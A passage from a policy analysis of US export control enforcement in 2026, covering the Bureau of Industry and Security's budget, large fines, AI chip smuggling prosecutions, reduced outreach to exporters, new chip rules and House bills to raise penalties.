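The 2026 enforcement request is calculated from Peters's statement that the president's budget called for a 123 percent increase. For 2027, Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) puts the enforcement request at $255 million, while Kessler's figure is $301 million. The two may count support costs differently. Both figures are more than twice the 2026 amount.

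Kessler said the money would raise enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. A further $11.7 million would add 38 positions, including engineers and other specialists who decide whether a product needed a licence, which many cases depend on. Kessler said the current enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. If so, some companies escape punishment even after BIS has heard about them.

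Congress had not passed a full-year budget for fiscal 2027 by early December 2026, more than two months into the year. The House committee's bill would give BIS the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The committee approved it 32 to 28 in May, with Democrats objecting to the wider spending package (Bloomberg Tax, *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill*, 2026). A Senate committee draft dated 12 November would give BIS $414,189,000, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026). Either amount would give BIS its largest budget increase in years.

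In the meantime, BIS depends on temporary funding. In September the House voted 370 to 48 for a stopgap that runs to 11 December, as Edwards reported in *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), proposed on 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. Stopgaps normally hold agencies near the previous year's funding, so BIS may be unable to hire most of the new agents until well into 2027.

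Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters had made a similar point, comparing the $87 million spent on enforcement in fiscal 2025 with about $279 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But nearly nine-tenths of that total came from Cadence and the helicopter fraud case, so the return in an ordinary year could be far lower. The argument is also in tension with deterrence, because BIS will have fewer companies to fine if heavier fines stop them from breaking the rules. The better case for more agents is that they prevent harmful exports, whether or not they bring in money.

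### Siemens, Seagate and the evidence on deterrence

Senate staff based their hopes for larger fines on a foreign bribery case. In 2008 the German company Siemens agreed to pay American authorities $800 million for violating the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials. The previous American record in a bribery case was $44 million. Including German fines, Siemens paid $1.6 billion. Axelrod said the case "got everyone's attention", and the staff wrote that it led many companies to invest in strong controls against bribery.

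The comparison is plausible, but it rests mostly on what lawyers wrote about the case and does not measure whether companies paid fewer bribes. It also does not isolate the effect of the fine, because in the following years the American authorities kept imposing large penalties, charged more companies that had ignored a high probability of bribery, and published guidance listing the warning signs. Companies may have responded to any or all of these.

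The export control equivalent of the Siemens case is that of Seagate, which BIS fined under the same rule that Bosch was breaking at the time. The fine made an impression on a potential supplier, which mentioned it to Bosch in June 2023. But Bosch's staff thought the rule did not apply to them, so the size of the fine made no difference, and the sales continued for another 15 months.

This is one exchange between two companies, but it suggests that a large fine works best on firms that already understand the rule. Evidence beyond anecdotes is hard to get because BIS only knows about the violations it finds. If BIS hires hundreds of agents and the number of cases rises, companies may be breaking the rules more often, or BIS may be catching a larger share of violations.

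### Front companies and the Super Micro case

The prosecution over Super Micro servers is a hard test for the idea that fines deter violations. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of the servers were sent to China through front companies, and BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. One of the three people indicted in March 2026, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and served as an executive vice president and board member.

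Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", has pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and an associate using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers, which they put on dummy servers to fool inspectors (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). If so, an official could visit the right warehouse, find the right number of machines with the right labels, and still miss the diversion. More checks would therefore help less than one would expect from their number alone, unless inspectors also switched the machines on.

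On 8 December prosecutors announced a revised indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege that he conspired to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China while working on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore company BIS put on the Entity List in November, as PBS News reported in *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Shao, Liaw and the third original defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, each face three conspiracy charges, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. Patel reports that Liaw's trial is due in March 2027.

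The maximum fine of twice the servers' value would be $5 billion, but BIS could not realistically collect that from a front company. Smugglers can set one up quickly and abandon it when investigators approach. Two people charged in August 2025 allegedly used ALX Solutions, a California firm formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it shipped. Others allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Lawyers call a defendant with too little money to pay what a court or agency orders "judgment-proof". Raising the maximum fine to four times the value has no effect on a company that could not pay even the smaller sum.

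Prison is a more credible threat than a fine to the people behind these companies, and it punishes the individuals who make the decision. A manager who arranges an illegal sale may collect a bonus now and leave shareholders to pay the fine later. But prison deters only people whom American authorities can arrest, and some of the organisers live in China.

Heavier fines could still affect smugglers indirectly. Front companies need other firms to sell them the chips, ship them and process the payments, and many of those firms have a great deal to lose. BIS can fine a seller that made an honest mistake, so a manufacturer has reason to ask whether an unknown Malaysian buyer has a building with enough power and cooling for a thousand servers. This is probably the best argument for larger fines in the chip trade. It is weaker where the smuggler is an insider, as prosecutors allege Liaw was, because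 a senior executive can often bypass the checks that fines are supposed to encourage.

### How much smuggling goes undetected

Nobody can calculate the chance of being caught without knowing how much smuggling there is, and prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators found. The known cases vary widely in size. The Super Micro case involved $2.5 billion of servers. Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, broke up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of AI chips. Its members allegedly relabelled the chips in American warehouses with an invented brand and described them as "adapters". The Janford case involved only about $4 million in known payments from China, and the ALX case about $1 million.

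These cases add up to roughly $2.7 billion, nearly all of it from one indictment. The government has not published the true value of chips smuggled over the same years, and the argument depends heavily on that number. If it were, hypothetically, $10 billion, investigators would have found about 27 percent of it. If it were $50 billion, they would have found about 5 percent. At a 30 percent margin, a twofold penalty that smugglers actually had to pay would deter them at the lower total but not at the higher one.

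Many restricted goods appear to reach China and Russia despite the controls. The Senate staff cited an August 2024 *New York Times* investigation that found forbidden chips widely available in China. They also cited research by the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, showing that Russia's imports of battlefield goods had largely recovered to pre-war levels by the end of 2023. These findings show that many buyers were evading the controls through intermediaries in other countries, whom American fines rarely reach. Both findings predate the recent large fines, so they cannot show whether those fines have worked.

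### Selling the same chips legally

Critics in both parties say the administration weakens its own threats by licensing advanced chips for China. On 13 January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for certain older AI chips with case-by-case review. By July it had approved licences worth about $10 billion for Nvidia's H200 chip, according to the congressional news service Legis1. That is four times the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, which Patel says included H200s.

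The critics' main concern is national security. In January testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published as FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), one witness said that "myths" were leading policymakers towards "a losing path" against China. Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, told the same hearing that denying adversaries advanced computing power was "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security", and then said he had taken the sentence from the Trump administration.

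Licensing policy also affects fines. BIS's guidelines allow a smaller penalty if BIS would probably have approved the sale, so a company caught shipping H200s without a licence can now argue that it would probably have received one. BIS does not have to accept this argument, but until January it presumed that it would refuse such licences, so hardly any seller could have made the argument.

Members of Congress raised two further complaints with Kessler in July, Legis1 reported. One was that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List for eight months, during a trade truce with Beijing. BIS resumed additions in November with Megaspeed. The other complaint was that BIS guidance of 31 May appeared to let Chinese companies keep Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips even if they had obtained them through smuggling or loopholes. Buyers who expect to keep smuggled chips will pay more for them, which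 raises the smuggler's margin.

Kessler replied that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached China. The licences also require independent testers in the United States to examine the chips, and exporters to screen their customers and show that the sales will not leave American buyers short. The government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. In its annual report, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it has also tightened other controls, for example by requiring licences for chipmaking equipment sent to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China.

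Kessler's answer about quantities addresses the harm done so far, but the $10 billion of approved licences could still lead to shipments. A better argument for the administration is that a Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler, so licensing may reduce the profit from breaking the rules. However, the tariff and licence conditions leave smugglers some room to undercut legal sellers, and they face no legal competition in Blackwell chips. Morrison Foerster expects licensing to give BIS more work, since officials will have to check that licensed buyers meet the conditions while still pursuing those who never applied.

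## The case that penalties need guidance alongside them

A heavier fine gives a company more reason to obey the rules but doesn't help it understand them. For this reason, CSIS was worried in September 2026 about the slowdown in training and outreach. The November follow-up by Powers, with experts from CSIS and the University of Georgia, set out steps to keep the resulting burden on companies manageable.

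Trade lawyers make a similar complaint. In June, Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) noted that BIS had asked for a historic budget increase without mentioning better licensing, outreach or guidance. Timura and Toussaint wrote that BIS used to keep in touch with industry through "extensive outreach and published guidance", but that many of its activities had since paused or slowed. The complaint is not simply self-serving. Law firms sell advice to worried exporters, but they would lose some of that work if BIS answered more questions for free.

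This position is compatible with heavy fines. Matthew Axelrod, who raised fines under President Biden, said that BIS "can't succeed by end-use checks and investigations alone" and needed companies to invest in compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*.

Outreach can also help BIS catch violators. In Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Reviewing Compliance Programs Amid Rise in Enforcement Scrutiny, Lawyer Says* (2023), trade lawyer Enslen described a "deliberate uptick" in visits and other contacts by enforcement agents. Enslen thought BIS wanted more tips about companies' competitors, which are "a lot easier" to get from exporters who know their local agent. If so, cutting outreach lowers the chance of catching violators, which matters as much for deterrence as the size of the fine.

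### Fines for misreading the rules

Two companies that had misinterpreted the EAR, Applied Materials and Bosch, owed nearly all of the money BIS imposed in fines in 2026. Miller & Chevalier wrote that recent enforcement had focused partly on "incorrect interpretations" of complex concepts, namely the thresholds for American content in foreign goods and the foreign direct product rules.

Neither case is a good argument for more government guidance, though. For four years, Bosch disregarded correct advice from its own staff and from other companies. Applied built its Korean route to keep a customer worth more than $1 billion a year. A company with that much at stake can ask BIS for a written advisory opinion before it ships.

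Still, a short public notice might have helped with Applied's error. Its trade staff borrowed the "substantial transformation" test from customs law. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* called this an important lesson for multinational manufacturers, whose compliance teams often handle both customs and export controls. BIS could have told them all in one sentence that the test does not apply to export controls.

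The argument for guidance is stronger for Integra, Exyte and the brush maker Coastal PVA, because none of them realised they needed a licence. Coastal sold to SMIC for three years before BIS contacted it, and earlier contact might have prevented most of those sales.

BIS then ordered Coastal to get the training it had lacked. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026), the company's compliance staff must complete a course within six months and tell enforcement officials in advance which one they have chosen. Coastal must also audit its compliance programme and share the results within nine months. Both BIS and Coastal would have been better off if the training had come before the violations.

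Guidance would not have prevented every violation. Seminars on the EAR do little to stop data-entry errors like the one at GlobalFoundries, and even less to stop a company like Cadence, whose staff had many clues that their customer was forbidden.

### The burden on small exporters

A company with ten foreign customers must learn many of the same rules as one with ten thousand. Container Manufacturing, the Ohio supplier of can-making parts, had nine employees in 2025, so hiring one export control specialist would have increased its workforce by 11 percent. Its $1 million fine came to about $111,000 per employee, compared with roughly $90 per employee for Bosch's $36.2 million fine.

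BIS charged the last two of Container Manufacturing's ten shipments as knowing violations, so ignorance explains only part of the case. But the first eight show how easily a small exporter can misunderstand what it has to check, because the company looked up its customer's name when it needed to check the country.

Coastal had less excuse, because it knew its brushes were going to SMIC and a free search of the Entity List would have revealed the problem. But a company won't think to search the list unless it knows that the list exists and can apply to something as ordinary as a brush.

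The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found this kind of inexperience in fiscal 2023, when its compliance staff reviewed seven exporters whose electronic export filings contained anomalies. According to BIS, most were small or medium-sized companies that had never had formal export control training. The staff explained the errors and offered advice, but also referred four of the seven cases to Export Enforcement.

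Guidance is a public good in the economic sense, because one company can use it without leaving less for others. If a thousand small exporters have the same question, BIS can publish one answer, or each company can pay a lawyer to find it. Without a published answer, some will not seek advice, and others will give up lawful foreign sales because they could not afford a penalty. Penalty figures do not include those lost sales.

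### How much outreach has slowed

The Bureau of Industry and Security published a detailed account of its outreach for fiscal 2023 but covered compliance assistance in two sentences for fiscal 2025. The table compares the two years.

| Activity | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and email enquiries | 39,304 | 35,516 |
| Annual Update Conference | 1,312 attendees | Held, attendance not reported |
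| Export control seminars | 9, with 1,237 participants | Not reported |
| Views of training videos | More than 46,381 | Not reported |
| Advisory committee meetings | 23 | Not reported |
| Reviews of compliance programmes | 27 | Not reported |
| Enforcement agents' outreach contacts | 1,813 | Not reported |

Through the advisory committees, specialists from companies and universities advise the Commerce Department on technology and draft rules. Committee members have security clearances, so officials can discuss classified information with them. The compliance programme reviews gave companies and universities an official opinion of their procedures.

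A missing figure does not mean the activity stopped. The two sentences for fiscal 2025 do not mention the Update Conference, but BIS held it on 18–20 March 2025. BIS's *Update Conference on Export Controls and Policy* (2025) lists 18 presentations, including ones on researching customers, semiconductor controls and preventing diversion. The seminars may also have continued without being counted.

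BIS had a reason to publish any good figures it had. ECRA requires BIS's annual report to cover help for exporters, "including specific actions to assist small and medium-sized businesses". BIS used that wording as a heading but named no such action under it, though it described its achievements at length elsewhere in the report.

Enquiries are the only activity with figures for both 2023 and 2025, and even these are hard to compare. BIS answered 4,755 more enquiries in fiscal 2025 than in 2024, a 15 percent increase that implies a 2024 total of about 30,761. The 2023 total combines 32,151 enquiries to the Washington counselling office with 7,153 to one in California. If the later figures also cover both offices, BIS handled 10 percent fewer enquiries in 2025 than in 2023. If they cover only Washington, that office handled 10 percent more.

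A rise in enquiries can also mean that exporters are more confused, or that they have fewer seminars to attend. The figure shows that BIS still answers exporters' questions, which matters to small exporters. But enquiries help only companies that already suspect they have a problem, while seminars and visits can also reach those that don't.

There is less information about 2026, and it is unclear whether BIS held an Update Conference that year. At least one advisory committee planned a mostly closed meeting for 2 June (Federal Register, 2026). Miller & Chevalier found that from January 2025 to June 2026, BIS engaged with the public less than usual.

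The evidence therefore points to a real slowdown but does not show how large it was. Fiscal 2023 may also be an unusually high baseline, because Enslen noticed the surge in agents' visits that year. The figures also do not show how much outreach improves compliance. In a 2023 survey, 95 percent of the seminar participants who responded rated the events "very good" or "excellent", but BIS did not report whether they later made fewer mistakes than other exporters.

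### Departures, a shutdown or a choice

The 43-day government shutdown cannot explain a slowdown in fiscal 2025, because it began in October 2025, after that fiscal year ended. It may have disrupted events planned for the following months.

Staff losses fit the timing better. Timura and Toussaint wrote that longtime senior officials had left or "been encouraged to leave", taking expertise and institutional memory with them. An agency that loses such people will struggle to run seminars on complicated rules, but its leaders are partly responsible for the shortage if they encouraged those officials to go.

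BIS also took on more work outside export controls. Sheppard Mullin counted a record 12 national security investigations, which can lead to tariffs, since January 2025 into imports such as copper, timber, drones and medical equipment. Different staff may handle these investigations, but the same leaders have to divide their attention between them and export controls.

Other evidence suggests a deliberate change in how BIS deals with companies. The law firm Sheppard Mullin cited reports that BIS had told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. But BIS told Congress that licensing officers had worked directly with companies during fiscal 2025. The law firm's account is second-hand, and both accounts could be true if the instruction came partway through the year or covered only some cases.

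Axelrod, by then in private practice, wrote with duRivage and Fang (2025) in *Action Steps To Prepare For Ramped-Up Export Enforcement* that tougher enforcement was also a recurring theme of the March 2025 conference, along with a greater focus on China. They noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke at length about export controls for the first time there.

BIS published 36 rules and notices on the EAR in fiscal 2023, but only nine between Trump's inauguration and the end of September 2025, so it could argue that exporters have had fewer new rules to learn. Timura and Toussaint observed that the new leadership prefers shorter, less technical rules. These are quicker to read but may leave more questions for BIS to answer. The low total is also a poor measure of how much exporters have to learn, because two of the most recent rules, on affiliates and remote access to chips, affect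 so many companies.

### Waiting for a licence

Companies can also use a licence application to get an official answer about a particular sale, so delays matter to those that want to comply. Delays also make it more tempting to get around the rules, as Applied did when it feared losing SMIC's business while it waited for a licence.

BIS's processing time averaged 62 days in 2025, only two days longer than the year before despite the shutdown, and well within the 90-day benchmark set by law. That seems at odds with Timura and Toussaint's report of the longest waits in more than 30 years.

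Part of the explanation may be that BIS's average covers only the applications it finished processing. Sheppard Mullin described a backlog and cited reports that BIS had put some licences on hold in 2025. An application still on hold at the end of the year would not count towards the average. Suppose 500 applications had each been waiting 300 days by then. Adding them to the roughly 30,500 that BIS processed would raise the average only from 62 to about 66 days.

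The average makes a general collapse in licensing unlikely. Complaints about slow licensing also predate the Trump administration. In February 2024, the International Sanctions and Export Control Society told BIS that its members were concerned about long waits and the difficulty of researching foreign customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trade Group Presents Export Compliance, Enforcement Challenges to BIS* (2024).

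### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, BIS's policy was to apply Entity List restrictions only to the organisations and addresses on the list. An exporter could check a buyer's details against the list and, if nothing matched, conclude that the Entity List did not require a licence. The suspended Affiliates Rule would also cover foreign companies at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. The same ownership test would apply to companies owned by parties on BIS's list of foreign military buyers and by some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

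The shares of different listed owners count together. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a distributor and another owns 20 percent, an exporter would have to treat the distributor as listed. Its name would not appear on any list, so the exporter would have to research who owns it, and perhaps who owns its owners. The Treasury already uses a 50 percent test for sanctions, and many banks and multinationals have the necessary ownership data, but a small maker of spare parts may have to buy it.

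In June 2026, Sheppard Mullin advised companies to assess their exposure before the suspension of the 50% Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November. Miller & Chevalier warned that the rule would then take effect without further action by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). News that BIS was extending the suspension to January came out only days before the deadline. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026), published on 7 November, linked the extension to the trade truce with Beijing.

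A small exporter now has to decide whether to pay for ownership research. If it waits and the suspension ends in January, its next shipment to a regular customer could be a violation. If it pays and BIS extends the suspension again, it will have spent money preparing for a rule that is not in force.

Private training is available to companies that can afford it. Defense Daily advertised a two-day American Conference Institute programme for 2026, with government officials among the speakers and "a special focus on the Affiliates Rule". The organisers evidently expected companies to pay for help with a suspended rule, though an advertisement is only weak evidence of demand.

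More BIS guidance would solve only part of this problem. Officials could explain what to do when a buyer's ownership is unclear, or promise a grace period once the suspension ends. But they cannot tell exporters whether the rule will take effect in January if that depends on negotiations with China.

### The remote access rule

The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips gives companies new duties and little time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes finding out whether anyone in China, Macau or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

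The licence requirement for data centres applies once they provide companies based in those places with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

The calculation is harder for a company with several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share work and data as a unified whole. An operator that serves Chinese clients from 400 H200s in each of two linked centres would exceed the threshold, even though neither centre would alone. The firm advised operators of several sites to consider separating Chinese clients' computing from other clients'. It called the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for industry to raise with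 BIS.

The duties continue after the sale. If a data centre later takes on enough Chinese clients to cross the threshold, its operator may need a licence for chips it already has, even if it played no part in the original export. Companies therefore have to keep monitoring their customers after the initial check.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day BIS published it. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to the restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Licence applications take 62 days on average to process, so operators would have to apply by 17 December to meet that deadline. But BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January, so many will have to apply before BIS can respond to their questions about what the rule means.

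The rule also changes advice that companies had relied on for years. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley says the new rule materially narrows that position but does not entirely overturn it. Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that followed the old advice now has reason to ask a lawyer about its past business as well as its future sales.

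In November 2026, BIS resolved another uncertainty, which it had left open for 18 months, by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in January 2025, and BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it. Until the rescission, Morrison Foerster notes, companies could not be sure whether parts of the rule that repeated earlier BIS guidance still applied. BIS helped by reminding exporters in May 2026 that the older licence requirements remained in force, but this came a year after the announcement.

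### The administration's reply

Officials can fairly say that most of the money from fines comes from companies with lawyers and compliance departments. Applied and Bosch would have known about the Entity List without free seminars. But small exporters' fines hardly affect the total, so this does not answer the complaint about them. The penalties against Integra, Exyte, Coastal and Container Manufacturing add up to $7.5 million, about 3 percent of Applied's.

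The administration has also published guidance. On 13 May 2025, BIS issued three documents about advanced chips, covering how to prevent diversion, when controls may apply to chips used for training AI models, and the risks of dealing in certain Chinese chips. These were relevant to companies in the AI chip trade but would have been of little use to a seller of brushes or can-making parts. In fiscal 2023, BIS and its partners had published at least six guidance documents on a wider range of subjects, including evasion of the Russia controls, Iranian drones and self-disclosure. In August 2024, BIS added compliance resources for universities (BIS 2024).

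Companies also learn the rules from settlement orders. In its order against Applied Materials, BIS explained in detail why assembling American equipment in Korea did not make it foreign, and lawyers passed this on to their clients within weeks. But this is an expensive way to explain a rule, since one company had to pay $252 million first, and small exporters without lawyers may never hear about it.

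In February 2026, Assistant Secretary David Peters told Congress that more resources would enable "more outreach to the business community", along with more investigations and training programmes. This is plausible, because enforcement agents made 1,813 outreach contacts in fiscal 2023, including 324 with companies or people that had exported to Russia. Container Manufacturing began its unlawful shipments to Russia that year, so this kind of outreach could have reached the company.

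The 2027 budget request would give Peters the staff for such visits but does not commit BIS to making them. Apart from 40 analysts for tariff investigations, the new positions that Sheppard Mullin lists are all for enforcement. The firm found nothing about reducing the licence backlog or improving guidance. Even if Congress provides all the money, an exporter that wants advice may therefore have to ask an agent whose main job is to investigate violations. A company that suspects it has already made a mistake will hesitate to ask.

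## What the bills before Congress would change

Congress is considering both heavier penalties and more help for exporters. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved four bills related to the dispute, but none had become law by early December.

| House bill | Lead sponsors | Main change | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 5853, ECRA Penalty Increase Act | Self (R), McCaul (R) | Higher maximum civil fines | 44 to 0 |
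| H.R. 8202 | Mackenzie (R), Castro (D) | Ten years to bring a case instead of five | 44 to 0 |
| H.R. 8288, Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act | Amo (D), Shreve (R) | Outreach plans and an annual conference | 39 to 5 |
| H.R. 8284, BIS License Administration Enhancement Act | McCaul (R) | Advisory committees and published licensing standards | 43 to 1 |

### A higher maximum fine

The penalty bill is less than a page long. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5853* (2025), the limit for one violation with a transaction value of V would be:

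Maximum fine for one violation = the greater of $1,200,000 and 4 × V

Senators Kennedy, a Republican, and Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version, S. 4883, in June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Increase of Civil Penalties Under Export Control Reform Act of 2018* has the same figures.

The new fixed sum in both bills is about 3.2 times the inflation-adjusted figure of $374,474. It is four times ECRA's original $300,000, which is the figure the bills replace. BIS would presumably adjust the new sum for inflation too.

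The bill raises the maximum penalty most steeply for sellers of low-value goods. The maximum doubles for a sale of more than $300,000, but rises to 3.2 times its current level for a sale below $187,237, where the fixed sum already applies. An exporter whose single misclassification leads to three violations on sales this small could owe up to $3.6 million, compared with about $1.1 million now.

The table applies the new limits to past cases. The bill itself would not reopen them.

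| Company | Actual fine | Present maximum | Maximum under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252.5 million | $252.5 million | $505 million |
| Haas | $1.5 million | At least $15.7 million | At least $50.4 million |
| Andritz | $1.6 million | About $13.9 million | About $43.2 million |
| Coastal PVA | $1.7 million, suspended | At least $6.7 million | At least $21.6 million |
| Container Manufacturing | $1 million | $3.7 million | $12 million |
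| Luminultra | $685,051 | About $749,000 | $2.4 million |

Applied paid the maximum fine, and Luminultra paid close to it. In the other four cases, BIS imposed fines far below the maximum. It could have fined Haas ten times as much under existing law, so a higher maximum alone gives little reason to expect a higher fine in a similar case.

### Which fines would rise

BIS's guidelines tie only two of the four base penalties to the legal maximum, both for egregious cases. The other two depend on the transaction value, which the bill does not affect. The table shows the highest base penalty for one violation.

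| Type of case | $1,000 part, now | $1,000 part, under the bill | $1 million sale, now | $1 million sale, under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious, disclosed | $500 | $500 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Non-egregious, undisclosed | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | $187,237 | $600,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Egregious, undisclosed | $374,474 | $1.2 million | $2 million | $4 million |

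Andritz and Bosch, which each paid half the value of their goods, would probably have paid the same under the proposed law. But if BIS had judged Bosch's case egregious and found it without the company's help, the base penalty could have reached at least $290 million, up from $145 million under current law.

The decision to call a case egregious would matter more under the bill. For an undisclosed sale of the $1,000 part, the base penalty could reach $1.2 million if the case were called egregious, but only $1,000 if it were not.

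The bill's higher penalties would do less to encourage self-disclosure than they appear to. In an egregious case, a company that reports a $1 million sale would cut its maximum base penalty by $2 million instead of $1 million, but the maximum it still faces after reporting would also double, from $1 million to $2 million. Disclosure would still halve the fine, so the chance of discovery at which a company would do better to report would not change.

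The new maximum could also affect non-egregious cases indirectly. BIS can raise a base penalty for aggravating factors up to the legal limit, and it can rewrite its guidelines without asking Congress. A higher limit also gives it more leverage in settlement negotiations. A company that rejects a settlement and asks for a hearing would risk a penalty at least twice as large as it does now, so even one with a good defence might prefer to pay.

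### When the first larger fines could come

Both versions of the penalty bill cover only violations committed on or after the day the bill becomes law. The first larger fines would come well after that day, because BIS would have to find a new violation, investigate it and settle the case.

Recent cases illustrate the delay. BIS sent Container Manufacturing its charging letter 17 months after the company's last shipment. It fined Bosch 21 months after the sales to Huawei ended and Applied 44 months after its last delivery to SMIC. Cadence settled almost five years after it stopped selling to the Chinese military university.

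If the bill became law at the end of December 2026 and a company broke the rules in January 2027, the fine would come in about June 2028 if the case moved as quickly as Container Manufacturing's, or in late 2031 if it moved as slowly as Cadence's. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor would probably impose most of the larger fines.

Because the maximum applies to each violation, a company that continued its illegal sales after the new limit took effect would face the old limit on its earlier sales and the new one on the rest.

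An exporter deciding whether to risk a sale would have to consider the new maximum penalty as soon as it took effect, even if nobody had yet paid it. But executives who respond more to headlines than to statutes might not notice it for years.

### Arguments over the higher maximum

Self argues for the bill mainly as a deterrent. In *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025), he called violations "national security breaches", not "minor paperwork errors", and said violators should "pay a price that actually hurts". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also backed the bill as a way to strengthen deterrence. The new fixed sum would match the $1.2 million that Peters cited as the State Department's penalty limit for unlawful arms exports.

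Self is right that some violations endanger national security, but others are paperwork errors, and the same maximum applies to both. His bill relies on BIS to tell them apart. It also would not raise the fines that are closest to symbolic. The base penalty for a non-egregious sale of a $1,000 part would still be no more than $1,000.

Based on the earlier deterrence calculation, the change would matter most to established companies with high profit margins and least to front companies that cannot pay.

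No committee member voted against the penalty bill. In *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026), Bloomberg Law expected the White House and industry to object to the package of export control bills the committee approved that day, but the concerns it described were about new limits on shipments of chipmaking tools.

The trade lawyers' complaint about missing guidance gives grounds for objecting to the bill. Under the bill, BIS could have fined Applied $505 million for what BIS accepted was a misunderstanding, and nothing in the bill would help companies find out what the rules mean.

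### The defence bill and the end of this Congress

Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* lists the committee's vote in April as the last action on the bill. WTFVote's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* shows nothing for the Senate version after its referral to the Banking Committee.

Supporters of such bills often try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for 2027 by October.

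Three other export control measures have a better chance of being added to the defense bill. China objected when lawmakers moved to add them in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wanted chip export measures kept out to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. But on 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

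*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the three measures as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The penalty increase is not among them, and it does not appear in *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of amendments for the House debate on the defence bill. Negotiators could still add it to the final text, but there was no public sign of that in early December.

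This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and supporters have to reintroduce it in the next Congress and win new committee votes. A bill that cleared committee 44 to 0 would probably do so again. Getting time for a vote in the full House and Senate may be harder, since seven months were not enough in 2026. Any delay would also postpone the first larger fines.

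Companies could face more penalties even if the maximum stays the same, because the three chip bills would create new rules that companies could violate. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment.

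### Ten years to bring a case

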